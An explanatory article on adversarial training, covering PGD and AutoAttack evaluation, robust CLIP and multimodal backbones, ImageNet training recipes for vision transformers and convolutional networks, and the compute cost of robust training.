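# Adversarial training at scale and adversarially robust foundation models

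## What is adversarial training, and what makes it hard to scale?

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks resistant to inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. At every training step, an attack alters the images to push the current network toward wrong answers, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The method has outlasted most rival defenses. Croce and Hein (2020) re-attacked over 50 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and the most robust ones all used some variant of adversarial training. The method also requires a lot of computation, and for years researchers ran it mostly on small networks and tiny images.

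### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly, within a stated limit, from one the model handles correctly. In the best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Training* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), adding a faint layer of computed noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

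A computer stores a colour image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Researchers divide them by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. They then set the "stated limit" by choosing a distance measure and a perturbation budget ε. The attacker may submit any valid image whose distance from the original is at most ε. Together these rules make up the threat model.

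Three measures of the size of an attacker's change are common. Suppose an attacker changes three colour values by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02 and leaves the rest unchanged. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any value, 0.02. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.05.

A budget of 4/255 in ℓ∞ therefore means that each colour value may move by at most four of its 255 levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. All 150,528 values may move at once. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, call this the most studied setting on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual ℓ2 budget there is ε = 3, which the attacker can spread evenly, changing each colour value by about two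 levels, or concentrate, turning three pixels from black to white. Concentration is even more effective under ℓ1, where the most efficient attack puts the whole change wherever the model is most sensitive.

Researchers use these measures mainly because they are easy to compute with, and none of them exactly matches what looks similar to a person. The choice of measure matters because a network trained against one kind of attack mainly resists that kind, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

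### The objective, and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

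$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f_θ the network and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. This formulation is attractive because it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

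Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8/255 and seven attack steps (PGD-7) of 2/255 each.

1. Take a batch of images, hold the weights fixed, and move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. (Ordinary training computes it with respect to the weights.) The sign of each entry tells whether raising that colour value raises or lowers the loss.
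3. Keep only the signs, and move every colour value by the fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any value that has left the budget, or the valid range from 0 to 1, to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the k steps of PGD-k are done.
6. Run forward and backward once more on the finished adversarial image, this time computing the gradient for the weights, and update the weights.

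In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where Π is the projection. If a colour value of 120 has a random start of 117 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth update would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back to 128, where it stays.

Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights, even though the perturbation depends on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. They also tested how well PGD approximates the maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended in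 different places, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The evidence supports the conjecture but doesn't settle it, because it comes from a few small images.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation than PGD, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD.

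### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack has altered each image within the budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, because one attack may succeed where another fails. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

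Croce and Hein found models whose apparent robustness was largely a numerical artifact. When a network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on that loss but only 40.22% under a mix of attacks (ℓ∞, ε = 0.031). Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD far more effective.

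Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD in which the user chooses only the number of iterations, not the step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks at preset points whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If fewer did, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the highest-loss image found so far.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. For 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published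 figure. One ImageNet model had a reported robust accuracy of 33.38% at ℓ∞ 4/255, but AutoAttack measured 27.6%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for classifiers, although Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Its robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack could succeed on more images.

### Reusing a pretrained network

Most people who need a large image model for a task start with a network that someone else has pretrained on a large dataset, rather than training one from scratch. They use this network as a backbone, the part that turns an image into a list of features, and attach a small component to it for the downstream task.

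The way to adapt a pretrained backbone to a new task with the least compute is a linear probe, which freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Full fine-tuning also updates all the backbone's weights, which usually fits the task better but can overwrite what the backbone learned in pretraining. Both methods can use clean images. Adversarial fine-tuning uses adversarial examples in this short second training run, whether or not the backbone was already robust. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), adversarial full fine-tuning took about 24 times as long as training a linear classifier on clean images. Robust pretraining instead uses adversarial training in the first, large run, in the hope that everyone who reuses the backbone will benefit.

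### CLIP and the models built on it

Much recent work starts from one particular backbone. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Each encoder outputs a vector, or embedding. For a batch of N pairs, write s_ij for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The contrastive loss is

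$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns along with the weights, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,768 captions, including its own.

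The same setup can classify images without training on the new task, which is called zero-shot classification. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and crane. The text encoder embeds "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a crane.", and the image encoder embeds the picture. Suppose the similarities are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented numbers) and τ is 0.01, a realistic value. Dividing by τ gives 27, 25 and 20. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.1%, so the prediction is dog. The three text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier.

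An attacker leaves the texts alone and changes the pixels, using the same gradient steps as before, until the image embedding lies closer to "cat". The gap is small, and ordinary CLIP has no defence against this. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's largest released CLIP falls from 76.6% to 0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255.

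Multimodal language models such as LLaVA inherit the problem because they feed features from CLIP's image encoder into a language model that writes the answer. Measuring their robustness on captioning needs a different test, because a caption has no single correct class to flip. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compare a stronger procedure called APGD-Ensemble with a single APGD run of 100 iterations against one reference answer. The ensemble first attacks at low numerical precision using several reference answers, sets aside the images whose score has already collapsed, and attacks the rest again at higher precision. For a LLaVA with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, the average captioning score (CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions) was 87.56 on clean images. At ℓ∞ 8/255, it was 38.98 under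 the single run and 13.03 under the ensemble.

### What gets hard at scale

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, when others had used it mainly on small problems. They obtained robustness to single-step attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) still described the field as centred on CIFAR-10 and on networks the size of ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still calls ImageNet challenging.

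The most obvious reason adversarial training is hard to scale is the extra gradient passes. Every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network before the weights are updated, so compute grows with the number of steps. *Double Visual Defense* puts the added compute at often five to ten times that of ordinary training, and CLIP training runs were already among the more compute-intensive in computer vision.

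Robust training also needs more data and a bigger network than ordinary training, partly because a robust classifier must give the same answer throughout a small box around every point. The boundary between classes then has to wind between the boxes. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the task from clean images predicted the same class for everything when trained against PGD. Debenedetti and colleagues point to a large generalization gap, meaning that networks are much more robust on the images they trained on than on new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tables, trained with additional images, reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, against 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. The two models differ in more than their data, so the comparison only suggests that extra images help. Every extra image and layer also adds computation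 to the additional passes that adversarial training requires.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. That is a large loss for someone whose images are mostly not under attack, and with a backbone, every downstream user would bear some of it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues link it to a shortage of training data. If they are right, a large enough dataset should recover at least part of the loss.

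## How are ImageNet classifiers trained to be robust?

The first adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, in 2016, had almost no robustness to multi-step attacks. By 2023, the best networks with around 90 million parameters classified about 56% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255. For most of this period, researchers kept PGD adversarial training and changed the network's architecture, the augmentation (random distortion of training images), the initial weights, and the number of epochs (passes through the dataset).

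### One-step training and logit pairing

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, on 50 machines. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each machine's batch with adversarial examples and weighted these by 0.3 in the loss. On ImageNet this mixture worked better than replacing the whole batch. They also drew ε at random for each image, from 0 to 16/255, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

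Kurakin and colleagues avoided training on FGSM images because of an effect they call label leaking. FGSM's single step depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern the step leaves in the image. As a result, networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues instead took one step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which doesn't require the correct label.

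Adversarial training raised accuracy against this one-step attack at 4/255 from 27.2% to 74.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. But accuracy against a multi-step attack with the same budget was only 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an undefended network. Training on multi-step examples didn't help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suspected that robustness to multi-step attacks might require much larger networks.

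*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) suggests why one-step training fails. A one-step attack finds the worst perturbation only if the loss rises roughly linearly from the image to the edge of the perturbation budget. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the network robust, by curving the loss surface around each image so that the gradient at the image no longer points toward a damaging perturbation. An attack that recomputes the gradient along the way can still find one.

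Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) say in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that they were the first to run PGD training on ImageNet. Training took about six days on 53 workers with one GPU each, with an effective batch of 1,600 images. Each update used both clean and adversarial images. The trained model reached only 3.9% accuracy against the strongest of their white-box attacks, which have full access to the network. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, four times the limit that later became standard.

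They then added a penalty for giving different outputs to the two versions of the same picture:

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

J is the ordinary adversarial training loss, x̃_i is the adversarial version of image x_i, f gives the logits (the scores before the softmax), and L grows as the two sets of logits move apart. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training labels a dog image and its adversarial version "dog" but gives the network no information that the two are more similar to each other than to images of other dogs. They reported that the penalty raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%.

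Other researchers later refuted this result with stronger attacks. The original test was weak because it used only targeted attacks of at most ten steps. A targeted attack has to push the image into one particular class, which is harder than causing any mistake. The paper still provided evidence that PGD training could converge on ImageNet.

### Why vision transformers needed a different recipe

Most later papers test with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, often on the 5,000 validation images that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Robust accuracy below means accuracy on this test unless another attack is named. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reached 33.2% with a ResNet-50 trained using PGD-3. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) reached 35.5% with a ResNet-50 trained using only one attack step. They replaced the usual ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, which is smooth.

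Bai and colleagues also tried vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, where an operation called attention lets every token take in information from every other. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A ViT has to learn this from data, so without a huge dataset it needs heavy augmentation. The usual set is MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another; RandAugment, which applies random distortions; and Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle.

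When Bai and colleagues combined this set with adversarial training on DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters, training collapsed. They prevented this by gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs, and the network reached 35.5%, the same as their ResNet-50. They concluded that transformers and convolutional networks are about equally robust when their size and training are similar.

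Debenedetti and colleagues suspected the recipe instead. Their main test case was XCiT-S12, a transformer variant with 26 million parameters. After ordinary training it beat ResNet-50 on clean images, 82.0% to 76.0%. After adversarial training with the standard transformer recipe, its robust accuracy was 28.7%, about seven points below ResNet-50. To find the cause cheaply, they trained 32 models on 100 of the ImageNet classes and then carried three changes over to the full dataset:

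1. They raised ε linearly from zero over the first ten epochs, so that the network didn't meet the full attack while its weights were still close to random. This added 0.7 points.
2. They dropped all four heavy augmentations and kept only random cropping, flipping and colour changes. This added 9.4 points.
3. They increased weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, from 0.05 to 0.5. This added 3.0 points.

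The result was 41.8% robust accuracy, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.7% to 72.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues think that heavy augmentation hurts because adversarial perturbations already make the task much harder, and that the network spends capacity on distorted images without generalizing better. They didn't test this directly, but they found that few-step attacks were more effective throughout training against a network trained with the light recipe, so it was learning from stronger examples.

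The recipe also raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%. It helped PoolFormer-M12, another transformer-like network, by less than one percentage point, and only with the old weight decay, because training was unstable with the larger one. The best small model it produced was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 29 million parameters that modernizes the ResNet design. ConvNeXt-T collapsed under the standard recipe but reached 44.4% under the light one.

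With one-step training, XCiT-L12, which has 104 million parameters, reached only 43.8% robust accuracy, less than the 45.2% of a model half its size. The larger network scored slightly higher against PGD-10 (52.2% to 51.5%), so that weaker test alone would have hidden the gap. Two-step training raised its robust accuracy to 47.6%. Its clean accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 82.7% after ordinary training.

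### Weaker attacks at the start of training

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) also concentrated on the early epochs. They ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each weight update, ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy on both datasets, which is chance level. Its gradients had exploded at the very start of training. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet with ordinary training, rather than from random weights, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points on average.

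They then weakened the attack in two ways that depend on a transformer's structure. Each block adds the output of its attention layer A to the layer's own input z, giving A(z) + z. When the attack computes its gradient, the chain rule therefore gives a factor of

$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1,$$

where u is normally 1. In attention random dropping, u is 0 with probability p, so the gradient sometimes skips the attention layer. In perturbation random masking, the attacker's changes are removed from a random share of the patches at every attack step. Both p and the masked share begin at 1 and fall to zero over the first epochs, after which training continues as usual.

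On ImageNet, Mo and colleagues trained for only ten epochs, with PGD-5. The two methods together raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B, a ViT with 87 million parameters, from 28.8% to 34.6%. Swin-B, a transformer of about the same size that works at several resolutions, as convolutional networks do, improved from 37.9% to 38.6%. This difference fits the idea that plain ViTs have particular trouble starting adversarial training. Ten epochs is too few to tell whether the gains would last. On the two small datasets, Mo and colleagues reported that extending training from 40 to 80 epochs didn't help, but longer training did help in later ImageNet experiments.

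### Heavy augmentation returns, and separate weights for clean images

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained a ViT-B from random weights with two PGD steps and the heavy augmentation that Debenedetti and colleagues had advised against. It reached 54.15% accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and one other attack, more than six points above XCiT-L12. They concluded that large models still benefit from heavy augmentation in adversarial training. However, the ViT-B also had a different architecture and trained for 300 epochs instead of 110, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

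This network was only a baseline for their main question, which was whether one network could learn from clean and adversarial images together without losing accuracy on either. The loss for such co-training is

$$\alpha\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

With α = 0.5 and all weights shared, a ViT-B reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

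In 2019, Xie and colleagues found that training on both clean and adversarial images could leave clean accuracy lower than ordinary training would. They attributed this to batch normalization, a layer that subtracts the batch's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. If clean and adversarial images have different means and standard deviations, one shared estimate of these statistics is wrong for both. Their method, AdvProp, uses separate batch normalization layers for each.

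Rebuffi and colleagues found that the separate scales and offsets were the important part, not the separate statistics. A ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched the robust accuracy of AdvProp. Layer and group normalization use no batch statistics, so they should have avoided the problem if Xie and colleagues were right, but they also needed separate scales and offsets to stay robust. Xie and Yuille (2019) had reported that group normalization did as well as separate batch normalization layers. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the weaker, targeted attack that Xie and Yuille used.

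A ViT needs even fewer separate weights. Along with the image patches, it processes a classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers. Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network one token for clean images and another for adversarial images, and shared the other 86 million weights. With α = 0.4, the network reached 83.8% clean accuracy with the clean token, compared with 82.6% for ordinary training. With the adversarial token, it reached 49.55% robust accuracy under the same mixture of attacks, 4.6 points below pure adversarial training. Training required attacks with at least two steps, because with one-step attacks the adversarial token gave no robustness.

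Attacked images aren't labeled as such, so it's unclear which token to use, and with the clean token the network has practically no robustness. Averaging the two tokens gives a single network whose clean and robust accuracy are in between. Changing the weights of the average after training trades clean accuracy smoothly for robust accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The same averaging failed for two networks that had been trained separately.

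### A convolutional stem and a warm start

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXts and changed the networks' first layers and starting weights before adversarial training.

A standard ViT has a patch stem, which converts each non-overlapping 16-by-16 patch to a token in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem (ConvStem), a design from earlier work on ordinary training. It has four layers of 3-by-3 filters that each halve the resolution, so a 224-by-224 image still becomes a 14-by-14 grid of tokens. For ConvNeXt, which uses 4-by-4 patches, they designed a stem with two such layers. The change adds 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% to those of ViT-S, a small ViT.

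Reducing the resolution gradually seems to matter. In one set of runs, ViT-S had 39.2% robust accuracy with its patch stem and 43.3% with the four-layer stem. Stems that reduced the resolution fourfold in the first layer reached 39.3% to 40.4%.

Adversarial training started from networks that other researchers had already trained on clean ImageNet images. Networks with a new stem first got another 50 to 100 epochs of ordinary training to adapt to it. The starting weights are not robust, but their low loss on clean images helps in the unstable first stage of adversarial training.

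Singh and colleagues then added their changes one at a time, so each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. All runs used two steps of APGD. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | ViT-S | ViT-S + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Start from clean-trained weights | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
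| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

For ConvNeXt-T, starting weights and augmentation each added almost five points, longer training added two, and the stem added about one. ViT-S gained most from the starting weights (7.3 points), followed by longer training (4.8) and the stem (4.1 in the last row), while augmentation had no effect at 50 epochs. The stem also made little difference for the larger ConvNeXt-B, which reached 54.3% without it and 54.4% with it after 50 epochs. For convolutional networks, the stem helps more against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which weren't part of the training.

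The order of the rows affects how much of the gain is attributed to each change. ConvNeXt training failed when heavy augmentation was used from random weights, so part of the gain in the augmentation row is due to the starting weights. This also explains much of the disagreement with Debenedetti and colleagues, who found heavy augmentation harmful when training from random weights. A network that can already classify clean images can cope with it. Rebuffi and colleagues successfully trained a large network, a ViT-B, with heavy augmentation from random weights, but Singh and colleagues point out that its 300 epochs allowed a gentler increase in the learning rate at the start.

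The effect of weight decay also depended on the recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues found a value of 0.5 best, but in the recipe of Singh and colleagues that value lowered ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem from 47.5% to 27.5%, and the ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%. A setting that helps in one recipe can therefore do serious harm in another, so it isn't safe to borrow one without retesting it.

More computation doesn't explain the gains over earlier work. Computation can be measured in forward and backward passes per training image, which is the number of epochs times one more than the number of attack steps. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues took 220 passes to reach 44.4% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues reached 46.5% with the same architecture in 150 passes, and 46.4% in 100 passes with a ConvStem and one attack step. Going from two attack steps to three in the long training run added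 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-T and 0.1 for ConvNeXt-B. Pretraining the starting weights on ImageNet-21k as well, a much larger labelled dataset, changed robust accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

The networks were more accurate when tested on images slightly larger than those they had trained on, even though a larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. At 256 by 256 pixels, the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, and its clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.9%. Singh and colleagues also trained their robust networks for 25 more epochs at 8/255. ConvNeXt-B then reached 33.2% robust accuracy at that perturbation size, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from random weights.

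### Transformers against convolutional networks

The table compares the main models at ℓ∞ 4/255. Most of the figures come from Singh and colleagues' comparison, which lists the ViT-B of Rebuffi and colleagues at 53.5%, slightly below the original paper's figure. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), working concurrently with Singh and colleagues, trained a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B for 300 epochs with three attack steps.

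| Model | Trained by | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 25.0 | 100 | 3 | 65.9 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Bai and colleagues | 25.0 | 100 | 1 | 67.4 | 35.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 26.0 | 110 | 1 | 72.3 | 41.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 28.6 | 110 | 1 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
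| ViT-S + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 22.8 | 300 | 2 | 72.6 | 48.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 28.6 | 300 | 3 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | 86.6 | 10 | 5 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 87.7 | 10 | 5 | 74.4 | 38.6 |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 104.0 | 110 | 2 | 73.8 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi and colleagues | 86.6 | 300 | 2 | 76.6 | 53.5 |
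| ViT-B + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 87.1 | 250 | 2 | 76.3 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 88.6 | 300 | 3 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 87.7 | 300 | 3 | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 88.8 | 250 | 3 | 75.2 | 56.3 |

Early comparisons of transformers with ResNet-50 gave different results depending on the training recipe. Transformers tied with ResNet-50 in Bai and colleagues' comparison and beat it by more than six points in Debenedetti and colleagues' comparison. But ResNet-50 was a weak representative of convolutional networks. With one-step training, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network only slightly larger than ResNet-50, beat both ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12.

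Modern networks trained with good recipes differ little in robust accuracy. After 250 epochs of training with two attack steps, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem reaches 56.1% and the corresponding ViT-B reaches 54.7%. In Liu and colleagues' runs, a transformer leads a ConvNeXt by 0.3 points. Singh and colleagues find no clear winner, because their ViTs are more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

One of their comparisons suggests that a network's layout matters at least as much as the choice between attention and convolution. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a ViT, with 16-by-16 patches and the same resolution from the first block to the last, but uses convolutions instead of attention. With patch stems and the full recipe, it reached 44.2% and ViT-S reached 44.0%, while ConvNeXt-T, which lowers the resolution in stages, reached 48.6%. This pattern is less clear with ConvStems, which raised ViT-S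 to 48.1% but the isotropic ConvNeXt only to 45.9%.

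## What does it cost to train a robust backbone?

The ImageNet recipes differ in many details, but they all need a lot of compute to generate the attack. The structure of the training step determines how much, so anyone can estimate a run's compute before starting it.

### Counting passes

PGD-k training takes k + 1 forward and backward passes per image, so PGD-1 takes two, PGD-3 four and PGD-10 eleven, where ordinary training takes one. For a whole run,

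$$\text{cost} \approx \text{images processed} \times (k+1) \times \text{cost of one pass}.$$

Images count every time the network sees them, so 200 epochs of ImageNet come to 256 million images.

The rule slightly overestimates the computation needed for adversarial training. Ordinary training on one image takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers. An attack step takes only about two, because it doesn't need the weight gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that one step of PGD-10 training takes 27 forward passes, about 20 of them for the attack. That run used TRADES, a loss that adds some passes because it compares the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. The total is nine times the computation of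 ordinary training, while the rule gives eleven times. The error is similar for most adversarial runs, so the rule works well for comparing them.

Most of the compute in one pass through a vision transformer grows in proportion to the number of patches. The comparisons between patches in attention grow with the square of that number, but they are only about 4% of the compute in a ViT-B with 196 patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches and a 112-pixel image has 7 × 7 = 49, so halving the side of the image cuts the compute to about a quarter.

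### Long and cheap, then short and expensive

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces AdvXL, which reduces computation by using fewer attack steps and smaller images. AdvXL first pretrains the network with PGD-1 on images shrunk to 112 pixels, then fine-tunes it with PGD-3 on 224-pixel images. On ImageNet, pretraining lasts 200 epochs and fine-tuning lasts 20.

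Wang and colleagues tested these choices on a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. The table compares their results for different ways of reducing the number of patches in the first stage. Every run includes the full-resolution fine-tuning, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20 at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Pretraining images | Pretraining compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, all patches | 1.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
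| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| One block of patches kept, 50% removed | 0.5 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| One block of patches kept, 75% removed | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Random 50% of patches removed | 0.5 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Random 75% of patches removed | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Shrinking the image to 112 pixels cuts pretraining compute by 75% and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Removing patches to save the same compute lowers it by 5.2 points if one central block remains and by 8.0 if the remaining patches are chosen at random. Wang and colleagues presume that resizing does best because it loses the least information, keeping the whole scene but making it less sharp. They didn't try a smarter way of choosing patches. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022)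 used the network's attention to decide which patches to drop during ImageNet training, and reports robust accuracy comparable to a fast baseline in most cases, in much less time.

The 75% reduction in compute applies only to pretraining. If one pass over the dataset at 112 pixels takes one unit of compute, a pass at 224 pixels takes four. Pretraining for 200 epochs at 112 pixels with PGD-1, which needs two passes per image, takes 400 units. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs at 224 pixels with PGD-3, which needs four passes per image, takes 320. The whole run takes 720 units instead of 1,920, about 62% less. Wang and colleagues put fine-tuning at around 60% of pretraining compute, but this calculation gives 80%. It gives 120% if fine-tuning uses 38.4 million images (30 epochs), the figure they list for the same model elsewhere in the paper.

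The attack in the first stage can be weak. Pretraining with PGD-1, PGD-2 and PGD-3 led to 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, while clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8% as the attack got stronger. PGD-3 doubles the compute of this stage and buys nothing. (Wang and colleagues describe the saving from PGD-1 as 100%, but four passes against two is a saving of half.)

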